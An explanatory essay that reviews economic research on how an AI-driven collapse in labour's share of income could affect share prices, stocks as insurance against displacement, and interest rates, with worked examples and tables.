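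Some of this shift may be a change in how companies pay people. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that official figures may undercount the shares and options that employees receive. If a manager starts taking half her pay in shares, measured wages could therefore fall and measured profit could rise.

### How the model values the stock market

Interest rates and investors' appetite for risk also changed after 1989, so rising profits alone do not explain the rise in share prices. Greenwald and colleagues separate these causes using a model with two groups. Workers spend their wages and own no shares. Shareholders live on what companies pay out, and theirs are the only preferences that affect share prices. This simplifies actual ownership, but the 5% of US households with the most stock own 76% of the market, and about half of households own none.

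Companies divide their output between shareholders and everyone else, and the division can change without affecting how much they produce. They also reinvest a fixed fraction of output before paying shareholders anything:

**Payout = (profit share − reinvestment share) × output**

If profits rise and companies reinvest the same amount, payouts to shareholders rise by a larger percentage than profits. Suppose profits are 12.3% of output and companies reinvest 5.8% of output, leaving 6.5% for shareholders. If profits rise to 13.3% of output, shareholders receive 7.5%, so profits rise by 8% but payouts rise by 15%. Greenwald and colleagues call this the leverage effect, and estimate that payouts move 1.89 times as much as profits in percentage terms.

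Four things change over time in the model: the profit share, output growth, the riskless interest rate and the price of risk, which is the extra return shareholders demand for bearing a given risk. Each has a slow-moving and a fast-moving part. Share prices respond mainly to the slow part, because a company's value depends on decades of payouts and one good year adds little. By the paper's estimates, a slow change in the profit share takes about 18 years to fade by half, compared with about five years for a slow change in the riskless rate.

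A higher profit share also makes stocks safer in this model. Suppose companies reinvest 6% of output. When profits are 8% of output, a rise to 10% doubles payouts, from 2% to 4%. When profits are 16%, the same proportional rise, to 20%, increases payouts by only 40%, from 10% to 14%. Shareholders therefore accept a lower risk premium when profits are high, which raises stock prices further.

Greenwald and colleagues fit the model to quarterly data, including profits, output, interest rates, share values, professional forecasts and a measure of the risk premium derived from options prices. The fitted model reproduces the stock market's value in every quarter. They can then hold three of the four causes at their 1989 values and let the fourth follow its actual path to see how much of the market's rise remains.

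### What raised share prices after 1989

After inflation, the value of US corporate equity per person rose 430% between 1989 and 2017. The table shows how much of that growth each cause explains, with the model's 90% probability range for each estimate.

| Cause | 1989–2017 | 90% range | 1952–1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution to shareholders | 40% | 19% to 66% | −18% |
| Economic growth | 25% | 19% to 30% | 108% |
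| Lower price of risk | 21% | −5% to 43% | 26% |
| Lower interest rates | 14% | 10% to 19% | −16% |

Redistribution alone would have nearly doubled the value of equity after 1989. In the earlier period, redistribution worked against shareholders, and the market gained only 150% in total, although the economy grew faster than it did after 1989.

Estimates of how much redistribution contributed vary widely, partly because nobody knows how long investors expected the higher profits to last. Greenwald and colleagues also calculate the effect of higher payouts alone, leaving out changes in the risk premium. In the main model, this effect explains 31% of the rise in equity relative to output. If investors had treated every change in the profit share as permanent, the effect would explain slightly more than the entire rise.

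Other economists attribute much more of the stock market's rise to falling interest rates. Greenwald and colleagues trace the disagreement to one assumption, that a fall in rates is permanent. When they adopt it, interest rates explain 74% of the rise. They reject it because forecasters at the time did not expect rates to stay where they were. Redistribution contributes almost the same amount either way, so the main result does not depend on which view of interest rates is right.

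In the fitted model, shares returned about 7.1% a year more than Treasury bills, but shareholders required a risk premium of only 5.4%. The other 1.7 points came from luck, largely a series of unexpected shifts of income from wages to profits. Past returns therefore overstate the risk premium by 32%. A pension fund that expects the historical return to continue is partly assuming that labour's share will keep falling by more than investors expect.

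### From a five-point shift to a collapse

On the fast path, labour's share falls by 33 percentage points in ten years while output grows 79%. If all 33 points became after-tax profit and companies still reinvested 5.8% of output, payouts would rise almost elevenfold. If the ratio of price to payouts stayed the same, share prices would rise by the same multiple by year ten. Discounted at 7% a year, the year-ten price is worth more than five times today's price, so shares would jump as soon as investors became sure of this outcome, and people who bought afterwards would earn only the ordinary 7%.

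That calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, in which the profit share stayed between about 8% and 20%. It is also sensitive to how much of the profit reaches shareholders. The table adds one deduction at a time, using illustrative figures for tax, investment and ownership.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Payouts as share of output | Payouts compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 points become after-tax profit | 39.5% | 10.9 times |
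| Government takes a third of the extra profit | 28.5% | 7.8 times |
| Companies reinvest 20% of output, not 5.8% | 14.3% | 3.9 times |
| A quarter of the remaining extra profit goes to companies the shareholder does not own | 8.8% | 2.4 times |

In the last row, payouts grow only a little faster than output, even though labour's share has collapsed. Non-wage income in the fast path includes depreciation, which would reduce payouts further.

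Higher taxes are plausible because large profits are politically visible. *A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026) suggests that record profits may be contributing to voters' sour mood even as they support the stock market. PIMCO, an investment firm, expects that a falling labour share could lead to more populist policies and government intervention. In Greenwald and colleagues' data, taxes did little to offset shareholders' gains, but those gains were much smaller than those on the fast path.

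Unlike taxes, reinvested profits still belong to shareholders, so building data centres delays payouts without reducing their value, provided the data centres earn the required return. If every company builds at once and the data centres earn less than that, shareholders lose some of the money. The leverage effect would also weaken, because it depends on investment growing only in line with output, and in an AI boom investment could grow as fast as profits or faster.

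Shareholders may not own the companies that receive the profit. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) notes that founders and early investors hold much of the relevant AI equity, and that some of the firms may not exist yet. Chip makers are mostly listed, so investors have a stake in them if they own the whole market, but not if they own only the chip makers' customers. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that profits in computers and electronic products rose 303% between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, while the economy grew 53.5% before adjusting for inflation. Fossil fuel profits rose 590%, so AI does not explain the whole profit boom. If land or energy became the scarce input, its owners could take income from both the chip makers and their customers.

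Cutting wages can also reduce companies' sales. A single firm that cuts its wage bill loses few customers, but if all firms do it, their customers have less to spend. The model cannot capture this because in it a shift from wages to profits leaves output unchanged. New shareholder wealth may replace little of the lost spending. In the calibration of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), each extra dollar of shareholder wealth adds about 1.6 cents to consumption.

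### Whether competition would remove the extra profit

Profits are already very high. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, puts them at 13.4% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, after they rose 23% in a year. This figure is not comparable with the 12.3% average, because GDP covers far more than corporations. Market strategists expect profits to grow another 25% by the end of 2027. Tully thinks this is unlikely, because workers will demand higher pay and high profits attract competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, for example, are designing their own chips to avoid paying Nvidia's prices.

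Tully reports that corporate profits were mostly 6% to 7% of GDP from 1945 to 2003, then averaged around 11% from 2010 to mid-2025 without returning to the old level. These figures fit poorly with a fund manager's claim, quoted in the same article, that corporate profitability is "the most mean-reverting series in finance". Greenwald and colleagues also find that the profit share changes slowly, and they cannot rule out from their data that it has no normal level to return to.

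AI could strengthen competition in some industries and weaken it in others. Software companies may lose customers who can now write their own programs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with AI coding agents. But purchased software's share of US investment still rose, so any loss of business has not yet shown up in the total. PIMCO expects the opposite for the largest cloud companies. These companies learn which tasks to automate next from how their customers use AI, and they could use that knowledge to raise their profit margins.

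Competition between companies would not necessarily restore labour's share. Suppose companies replace workers with machines and save $10 billion a year for ever, and investors require a 7% return. If the machines cost almost nothing and no rival can copy them, the saving is a rent, meaning income above what is needed to attract capital. Existing shares gain $143 billion in value ($10 billion / 0.07). If companies instead have to buy $143 billion of robots to save the same amount after depreciation, the stock market's total value still rises by $143 billion. But investors have paid $143 billion for the robots, so existing shareholders are no better off, even though workers lose as much income as in the first case.

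Owners of existing machines can lose income even when labour's share falls. In Yango's model, a 10% increase in AI capital lowers labour's share by about 1% and the rental income from each unit of AI capital by 4.7%. Owners of AI capital receive more as a group because there is more of it, but someone who owned a server before the expansion and bought no more receives less.

Greenwald and colleagues' result is hard to apply to AI mainly because, in their model, a higher profit share requires no additional capital, so shareholders gain as they would from an economic rent. That may fairly describe the years since 1989, when several other studies they cite find that companies gained market power. But if automation made labour's share collapse, it would probably require an enormous amount of new AI capital, and much of the income from that capital would only repay the people who financed it.

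### The risk of a change in capital's share

If the division of income matters so much to shareholders, they should care which shares do well when it changes. In *Capital Share Risk in U.S. Asset Pricing*, Lettau, Ludvigson and Ma start from an extreme case in which workers own no shares and shareholders earn no wages:

**Shareholders' consumption = total consumption × capital's share of income**

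Shareholders should demand a higher average return for holding a stock that rises with capital's share of income, because it pays most when they are already doing well and falls when they are doing badly.

Lettau and colleagues test this on US shares from 1963 to 2013, grouped by features such as company size and share price relative to the company's accounting value. They measure how closely each group's returns over one or two years follow growth in capital's share, then check whether the groups that follow it more closely earned more on average. Using two-year returns, this single measure explains 74% of the differences in average return between the groups. For groups sorted by both size and price relative to accounting value, it explains 80%, compared with 69% for the standard three-factor model that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French designed to explain those groups' returns. It also helps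 explain differences in average return among corporate bonds, options and some other assets.

But it cannot explain differences in average returns between industries. That is a serious gap for thinking about AI, which could enrich some industries and ruin others. It also fails for currencies and commodities, and gives the wrong sign for many portfolios based on momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning.

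If Lettau and colleagues are right, an accountant who fears automation can earn a premium for holding stocks that protect her against it. Stocks that rise with capital's share of income gain value when wages are losing ground, but they are risky for rich shareholders, who set the price and therefore demand a higher return. The premium would shrink if the investors who set prices feared displacement by AI themselves and bid up the stocks that protected them.

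### Which companies gain from AI

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave investors a reason to revalue companies whose staff did work that AI might take over. To identify these companies, Gregor Schubert and his colleagues divide each job into its tasks and assess how exposed each task is to generative AI, as he explained in a talk for the Atlanta Fed (2026). *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) finds that companies with more exposed workforces gained 5% relative to those with less exposed workforces in the two weeks after the release.

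This could mean that investors expected AI to replace staff or to make them more productive. Eisfeldt and colleagues distinguish the two by whether AI can do the core tasks of a job, such as translation for a translator, or only supplementary ones, such as invoicing. Companies' later hiring and profits support the replacement explanation. That fits the idea that shareholders gain what workers lose, but a 5% difference between two groups does not show whether shares as a whole gained, because it could come from one group rising or the other falling.

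*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how each company's share price moves in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. It tracks AI use through requests to more than 400 models on OpenRouter, a platform that handles about 2% of worldwide use. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the fifth of companies with the most positive response outperformed the fifth with the most negative by 0.6% a week. The response was most positive in retail and most negative in health and non-durable goods, so the pattern is not confined to technology companies. The gap in returns was only 0.1% a week across developed countries, and statistically insignificant in emerging markets.

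A gap of 0.6% a week compounds to about 37% a year, which is far too large to be a lasting reward for risk. More likely, investors kept raising their estimates of what AI would do for the exposed companies. The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over the five days around releases of leading models, which fits this explanation. But the gap was still 0.34% a week when Borri and colleagues left out the release weeks. The sample is short, covers an unusual boom and overrepresents software developers, so it is weak evidence about future returns.

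Investors' judgements seem to predict hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures companies' exposure to AI agents by how positively their shares respond to growth in the use of agents. These agents carry out multi-step tasks and use other software. One standard deviation more exposure predicts 2.1% lower growth in job postings over six months and 3.2% over nine. The effect is concentrated in junior jobs, and advertised wages do not fall. This is consistent with companies starting to save on labour, although job postings do not measure the wage bill or profits. Companies with more exposure to AI use in general also increase their capital spending faster, by about 9% per standard deviation, so some of the gains are likely to go into investment before they reach shareholders.

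AI can also destroy a company's business. The same paper cites Green, Li and Papanikolaou, who found that companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of the Cowork plug-ins, which extend an AI agent for office work. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes a sharp repricing in February 2026 of companies connected with updating old software, after news that AI agents could speed up that work.

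When a rival's technology displaces a company, its owners and workers tend to lose together. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' descriptions of their technology with other firms' patents to identify those at risk of displacement. Greater displacement is associated with lower profits, revenue and employment. An employee who holds the company's shares could therefore lose her job and her savings at the same time. A fund that owns the whole market would also own the rival, but only if the rival is listed.

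## Stocks as insurance against being displaced by AI

An asset that pays out when its owner loses her income is worth more to her than its average payoff. Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI ends the accountant's career next year, forcing her to halve her spending. A ticket that pays $100 if that happens pays $3 on average. But if her risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times (2²) as much to her once her spending has halved, so she would pay up to about $12 for the ticket. Paying that much would be reasonable even though she would lose $9 on average.

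Shares that rise when AI displaces workers would partly insure their owners against being displaced. Their prices could then be high relative to their expected dividends, and their average returns low, without any bubble. Whether AI stocks provide this insurance depends on who gains from AI and who sets share prices.

### Companies that nobody can buy yet

People who own a piece of every listed company can still lose from innovation. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) attribute this to new inventions belonging largely to newcomers. If inventions raise output from 100 to 110 and newcomers receive 17 of the 110, everyone else is left with 93, which is 7% less than before.

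*The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Garleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2008), an early draft, sets out the mechanism most plainly. Some newcomers are inventors who found companies, and their products take customers from existing companies. Others are young workers whose skills suit the new technology, while older workers' skills lose value. Existing investors could insure themselves only by buying stakes in the new companies before they are founded, when the inventors may not even have been born. In 1995, for example, no investor could buy shares in Google, because its founders were still students and had not yet started the company.

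In this model, companies that depend on existing products do badly when their owners are falling behind economically, so investors require a higher return from them. Growth companies, which will develop some of the new products, are the closest thing to insurance, so investors accept a lower return from them. Because newcomers threaten existing companies as a group, the stock market has a higher risk premium than it would if investors also owned future companies.

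Garleanu and colleagues test the idea by comparing what different generations consume. If innovation favours newcomers, people who enter the economy in an inventive period should keep consuming more than those who entered earlier, and growth stocks should beat other stocks in the same period. In the data, the consumption gap and the relative return on growth stocks move together. This supports the idea that innovation displaces people, but the evidence comes from ordinary innovation, long before generative AI.

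The model is less encouraging for shareholders than that of Greenwald and colleagues, in which existing shareholders gain what workers lose. It also keeps wages at a constant fraction of output, so it does not describe a collapse of labour's share. Innovation in the model moves income from older workers to younger ones and from old companies to new ones. If AI replaced workers of every age, the young would gain only if they owned the new companies.

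### A price for the insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* applies this reasoning to a sudden leap in AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand.

The model has a typical household, which sets the prices of listed shares, and a group of AI owners with private stakes that the household cannot buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", which raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls to 75% of its previous level (0.5 × 1.5). This 25% loss is comparable to the 32% fall in total wages on the fast path, but it happens at once. Listed AI stocks initially pay 15% of all dividends, and a singularity raises this to 32%.

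Without extinction risk, the price-dividend ratio is

**Price / dividend = A / (1 − A)**

**A = 0.96 × 1.02^(−3) × [(1 − p) + p × 0.75^(−4) × dividend growth in a singularity]**

A is what the household would pay today for next year's dividend, per dollar of this year's dividend. On the same basis, the value of all future dividends is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A / (1 − A). The 0.96 reflects impatience, the 1.02 reflects ordinary growth of 2% a year, and p is the yearly chance of a singularity. The exponents come from a risk aversion of 4, which makes an extra dollar worth 0.75^(−4), or 3.16, times as much after a 25% fall in consumption.

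With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the price of non-AI stocks takes a few lines of arithmetic:

1. Total dividends rise by half, but the non-AI share of them shrinks by a fifth, so non-AI dividends grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.
2. The bracket is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.028.
3. The part before the bracket is 0.905, so A = 0.905 × 1.028 = 0.930.
4. The price-dividend ratio is 0.930 / 0.070 = 13.3.

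AI stocks' dividends grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.32 / 0.15 = 3.2. That raises A to 0.987, and the formula gives a ratio of about 76, but the correct figure in the model is 26.5.

The short formula is wrong for AI stocks because it assumes that every later singularity would multiply their dividends by 3.2. Once AI stocks pay 32% of all dividends, they have less room to expand, so a second singularity would raise their share to 46% and multiply their dividends by only 2.1. Investors would therefore pay only about 19.5 times dividends for AI stocks after the first singularity. The exact calculation starts from a distant future in which AI stocks pay nearly all dividends and works backwards. The short formula is exact for non-AI stocks because their dividends grow by the same factor in each singularity.

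AI stocks cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks, although a singularity is expected only once a century. Part of the difference is because their dividends would grow more in a singularity. To separate this from the insurance value, one can solve the same equations for investors who lose nothing in a singularity, or who gain from it.

| What happens to the investor's consumption in a singularity | AI stocks | Other stocks |
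|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| Stays the same | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Rises by 50%, in line with the economy | 9.1 | 8.8 |

The singularity is equally likely in every row, and AI dividends grow by the same amount. More than half of the AI stocks' price in the first row therefore comes from the household's fear of losing income.

AI stocks would only partly insure a worker against displacement. If a singularity occurred, their price would rise by a factor of about 2.35, because dividends would more than triple but investors would pay less per dollar of dividends. An accountant with $100,000 in AI stocks would gain about $135,000, but if her pay fell by 25% for the rest of her career, her human wealth would drop by about $345,000. Investors as a group also can't buy more AI stocks than exist. When they all want more, they bid up the price until they are content with what they already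 hold, so the people who gain are those who already owned the stocks.

### Extinction and transfers

The model allows some singularities to cause human extinction. This possibility lowers the price of all stocks, especially AI stocks, because insurance is useless if nobody survives to collect it.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI / other stocks, no extinction risk | AI / other stocks, if a fifth of singularities cause extinction |
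|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 / 9.8 | 10.2 / 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 / 11.1 | 13.8 / 10.6 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 / 13.3 | 20.5 / 12.0 |

A government could provide the insurance that markets lack. In the model, it taxes AI owners' consumption after a singularity and gives the proceeds to the household, and a higher tax rate wastes a larger fraction of the money. If the household starts with 70% of total consumption and a 20% tax wastes a tenth of what it raises, then by the paper's equations the transfer is just enough to keep the household's consumption from falling. If investors were sure that the government would do this, AI stocks would trade at about 12 times dividends instead of 26.5, even before a singularity. A tax on AI companies' profits would lower the price further, because it would also reduce dividends.

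The paper's larger singularity multiplies output by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax would then leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted 27% of the proceeds. Without transfers, AI stocks have no finite price in this case, because the extra value of a dollar after the singularity outweighs all discounting. The same formula gives an infinite price for non-AI stocks, which are supposed to be worse insurance. No household could pay an infinite price, so this result shows only that the model breaks down for such an extreme event.

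People who can't insure themselves against being displaced by AI might prefer to stop its development. In one example, 70% of singularities enrich the household and 30% displace it. A very cautious household, with a risk aversion of 10, would permanently give up 1% of its consumption to prevent all singularities. If it could buy the AI owners' private stakes, it would let development go ahead.

Chen warns in the preface that Proposition 3, the general version of this result, is incorrect as written because it includes extinction risk. In the equations, well-being is negative at any level of consumption and zero under extinction, so a household would prefer extinction to survival. The proposition and the example both hold without extinction risk.

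### Whether the people who set prices fear displacement

In the model, the same household fears for its income and sets share prices. In reality these may be different people, because many workers own few shares or none. A rich investor who lives on dividends might gain from a singularity, which would put her in the last row of the first table, where AI stocks are hardly more expensive than others. Lettau and colleagues' evidence suggests that investors like her set share prices. The insurance argument depends on investors who have a lot of money in shares and a lot to lose from AI, perhaps well-paid professionals or the owners of businesses that AI could replace.

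Listed AI companies may also fail to capture the gains, and the jump in their share of dividends from 15% to 32% is only an assumption. If their dividends grew only as fast as the economy, their stocks would trade at about 15 times dividends in the model, like all other stocks. If newcomers took their customers, as in Gârleanu and colleagues' model, AI stocks could fall when workers lost their jobs.

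High stock prices could also reflect ordinary optimism about dividend growth. If dividends grow steadily, a stock priced at 26.5 times its dividends has a discount rate about 3.8 percentage points above its dividend growth rate, compared with 7.5 points for a stock priced at 13.3 times. The gap could be smaller because investors accept a lower return in exchange for the insurance or because they expect dividends to grow faster, and we cannot tell which from the price alone. *Hedging the Singularity* notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. It acknowledges that this partly reflects earnings growth, that the NASDAQ contains many companies unrelated to AI, and that the S&P 500 contains many AI companies.

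Returns over a long period would be better evidence. In the model, AI stocks return 5.8% in a year without a singularity and other stocks return 9.7%, so the insurance costs nearly four percentage points a year. AI stocks still return less on average when the occasional singularity is included, 7.3% against 9.9%. Borri and colleagues found that companies whose shares responded best to AI use outperformed between 2024 and 2026, the opposite of the model's result. That could still be consistent with insurance, because prices rise while investors are becoming more worried, and low returns follow only afterwards. But rising hopes for AI profits would produce the same pattern.

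### Companies that can automate their own work

In *Labor-Technology Substitution*, Zhang (2019) uses decades of data from earlier waves of automation and finds that investors treat companies that replace workers as insurance, at least in recessions. A company that employs many people in routine jobs, such as clerks or bank tellers, can replace them with machines. Switching interrupts production, so the company loses least by doing it when business is slow. The savings then offset some of the recession's effect on shareholders.

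Zhang measures routine workers' share of each company's wage bill using official US data from 1990 to 2014, which cover 62% of national employment. He compares companies only with others in the same industry. When growth is weak, those with more routine labour buy more machines and cut more routine jobs, and in recessions they lose less market value. Shares in the fifth of companies with the most routine labour are over 20% less sensitive to market movements than shares in the fifth with the least, and return 3.9% a year less. Routine jobs made up 89% to 94% of all jobs lost in the three US recessions between 1990 and 2009, so shares in companies with more routine labour held up relatively well when routine workers needed money.

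Knesl (2018), in *Automation and the Displacement of Labor by Capital*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he considers what happens when competitors automate too. If one delivery company replaces its sorting staff with machines, it can cut its prices and win customers, so its rivals have to do the same. Once they have all automated, prices are lower and no company has an advantage, but each has had to pay for its machines. Profits therefore fall, even though automating was a sensible decision for each company.

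In the data, companies with the most replaceable labour relative to their capital cut jobs and buy more capital when the quality-adjusted price of machines and software falls. Their sales and profitability still drop, especially in competitive industries. Their shares therefore lose value when workers face a higher risk of displacement, and investors earn about 4% a year more for holding them. The published version, Knesl (2023), reports the same premium.

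Both findings can be right, because about 70% of the variation in Knesl's measure is between industries, whereas Zhang removes differences between industries. The shocks also differ, since Zhang's companies automate in response to a recession and Knesl's in response to cheaper machines. In both cases, shares that hold up when workers are in trouble earn less than shares that fall.

A sudden improvement in AI is closer to Knesl's shock, because it makes a substitute for labour cheaper for every company at once. An accountant might buy shares in accounting firms, expecting them to profit from replacing her, but competition could force the firms to pass the savings on to their clients. Shares in whichever companies sold the AI would protect her better, unless competition wiped out their profits too.

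## Interest rates: faster growth against the saving of the rich

Risk premiums differ between assets, but the riskless interest rate is part of every asset's discount rate. When the riskless rate changes, bonds, shares, land and future pay all change in value, even if the income expected from them stays the same.

Bonds show this most simply, because their payments are fixed. Suppose the government sells a 30-year bond for $100 that pays $3 a year and returns the $100 at the end. If rates then rise from 3% to 5%, new bonds pay $5 a year, so nobody will give $100 for the old one. Its price falls to $69:

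**Price = $3 × (1 − 1.05^(−30)) / 0.05 + $100 / 1.05^30 = $46 + $23**

The table shows how the same change affects other assets. The share is the one from the earlier example, with a $5 dividend that grows 2% a year and a risk premium of 4%. The future pay is the 35-year-old accountant's. All rates are after inflation.

| Asset | Riskless rate 3% | Rises to 5% | Falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year bond | $100 | $96 | $104 |
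| 30-year bond | $100 | $69 | $152 |
| Share | $100 | $71 | $167 |
| Accountant's future pay, discounted at 2 points above the riskless rate | $1.38 million | $1.10 million | $1.78 million |

Mortgage rates and the discount rates of pension funds tend to follow long-term bond yields, so it matters a great deal which way a collapse of labour's share would push interest rates. Economists disagree about the direction. Faster growth should raise rates, but they could fall if income moves to people who save most of it.

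### Why growth should raise rates

People who expect to be richer have less reason to save. If everyone learned that their income was about to grow much faster, many would want to borrow against it and spend now. They can't all borrow at once, so the interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to wait. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey formula:

**Interest rate = impatience + curvature of utility × consumption growth**

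Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone as she gets richer. If curvature is 1, a person who will consume 6% more next year values an extra dollar next year about 6% less than one today. If she also discounts next year by 1% out of impatience, she will lend $100 only if she gets back about $107.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the formula to ask whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. With impatience of 1% and curvature of 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, close to rates in rich countries at the time. Growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI, gives a rate of 31%. They add that AI which threatened to kill everyone would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In the formula, a 1% yearly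 chance of extinction has the same effect as raising impatience by one percentage point.

Long-term real yields, the yearly returns on bonds after inflation, should therefore rise well before such growth arrives. The ten-year US real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues calculate that this would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, based on the past relationship between yields and later growth, but they warn against taking the figure seriously. Real yields have since risen, sharply according to Rachel (2025) in *What next for r∗?*. But at the values above, even a ten-year real yield of 3% would imply consumption growth of only 2% a year, so yields would have to be much higher to point to the fast path.

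The link between growth and rates also looks weaker in the data than in the example. When forecasters in up to 89 countries raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. By that estimate, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 6% would raise rates by about two points, as in the first table, rather than four. Changes in expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the changes in rates. The main regressions also leave out any revision of more than half a point between surveys, so a four-point revision is far outside the range they cover.

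Curvature also determines whether faster growth raises share prices, because it sets how much the discount rate rises when dividends grow faster. The table assumes that dividends grow at the same rate as the economy forever, impatience is 1% and the risk premium is 4%.

| Curvature | Price-dividend ratio at 2% growth | At 6% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 |

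The regressions imply a curvature of about 0.5, but Chow and colleagues also cite an estimate from mortgage borrowers' behaviour that implies 10. Saying that AI growth must lift the stock market means taking a side between these estimates. A shift of income from wages to profits would help shareholders in every row of the table.

Companies' demand for funds also pushes interest rates up. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. Any of this money that they borrow, or would otherwise have lent, leaves less for other borrowers.

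Even in the standard theory, faster growth does not always raise rates. If people are unsure how AI will affect them, they save as a precaution. This lowers the rate by half the variance of consumption growth times the square of curvature. With a curvature of 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in next year's consumption growth would lower the rate by two percentage points. New products could also weaken the effect of growth. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become, and they have no reason to save less.

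### Whose consumption counts

The numerical examples use one growth rate for everybody. On the fast path the economy grows 6% a year, but total wages shrink 3.8% a year while all other income grows 11.8%. If each group's consumption follows its income, the Ramsey formula, again with impatience of 1% and curvature of 1, gives three very different interest rates.

| Whose consumption goes into the formula | Growth a year | Interest rate |
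|---|---|---|
| Workers | −3.8% | −2.8% |
| The whole economy | 6% | 7% |
| Owners of capital | 11.8% | 12.8% |

A worker who saw this coming would save even if she lost 2.8% of her savings a year. An owner would borrow at any rate below 12.8%. If they could trade freely, workers would lend to owners at a rate somewhere between the two.

But many workers have nothing to lend. An accountant who spends her whole salary on rent and childcare has no effect on bond prices, however worried she is. If all workers were like her, the owners would set the interest rate, and it would be high. Workers' fear could keep the rate low if many bondholders live mainly on their pay, perhaps as professionals saving for retirement.

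Chow and colleagues consider an economy in which people cannot insure their incomes. The person who most wants to save then sets the interest rate, and the risk to her own income lowers it. They conclude that faster growth still raises rates, but this depends on her income rising when the economy grows, and on the fast path a worker's income falls instead.

Caleb Maresca of New York University models this possibility. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the riskless rate falls to near zero. The risk premium on shares widens from 6% to over 20%. Bonds and shares can therefore reprice in opposite directions, which a single economy-wide discount rate would hide. Maresca concludes that low bond yields are poor evidence that investors doubt AI.

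### More income for people who save more

Rates can also fall even if nobody is afraid, because rich people save a larger share of their income. Suppose owners save 30% of theirs and workers 5%. On the fast path, 33 cents of each dollar of output move from workers to owners, which adds about 8 cents of saving. If borrowers such as companies building data centres, governments running deficits and families buying houses don't want to borrow that much at the current rate, the rate drops. The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi call this the saving glut of the rich.

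Higher saving has lowered interest rates substantially before. Rachel finds that the natural rate of interest in advanced economies fell by about 5 percentage points over half a century, and that changes in the supply of capital mattered more than changes in the demand for it. Inequality does not explain the whole decline, because people also had other reasons to save more, such as longer retirements.

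Whether saving outruns investment in an AI boom may depend on the stage of the boom. In Caballero's (2026) model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, interest rates rise while companies are building AI capital and end up lower once it is in place.

### How the boom works in Caballero's model

Besides AI capital, the model has conventional capital, which is the buildings and equipment that workers use. Firms put each new dollar into whichever earns more. While capital is scarce, that is always conventional capital. Once buildings and equipment are plentiful enough, an extra worker adds more value than extra equipment, so firms start buying AI to do a worker's job.

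AI capital earns exactly the wages it replaces. If a rack of servers does half the work of an accountant paid $80,000 a year, its owner receives $40,000 a year. The return on capital normally falls as firms install more of it, but here the return stays constant for a while because firms add AI labour and conventional capital in proportion, so neither becomes too plentiful relative to the other. Returns start to fall only when something limits AI, such as the supply of electric power.

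Workers in the model own nothing and spend all their wages. Capitalists own everything and like being wealthy for its own sake, so the richer they are, the lower the return at which they are content to hold their wealth. In the long run,

**Interest rate = impatience / (1 + strength of the wish for wealth × wealth)**

This gives the same economy two possible resting points. In Caballero's numerical example, capital in the AI stage pays 8.90% of its replacement cost a year. At the start of that stage, owners need 9.04% to cover depreciation and the return they require, so they let capital shrink back. By the end of it, they are richer and need only 8.68%, so they keep building until the AI limit brings returns down. The threshold between the two outcomes is where they need exactly 8.90%. If wealth did not affect saving, the required payment would not fall and there would normally be only one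 resting point.

The table works out the example from the model's equations. The numbers are illustrative and Caballero does not fit them to data.

| | Low-capital economy | Threshold | High-capital economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital | 100 | 111 | 133 |
| Long-run interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Labour share | 67% | 65% | 62% |
| Wage | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Owners' income before depreciation | 100 | 109 | 125 |

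An economy that starts in the first column stays there if investors judge returns correctly, because the interest rate falls low enough to justify a large stock of AI capital only after owners have accumulated it. In the model, capital passes the threshold because investors mistakenly believe that AI capital earns an extra return. They bid up its price, which makes it profitable to build more.

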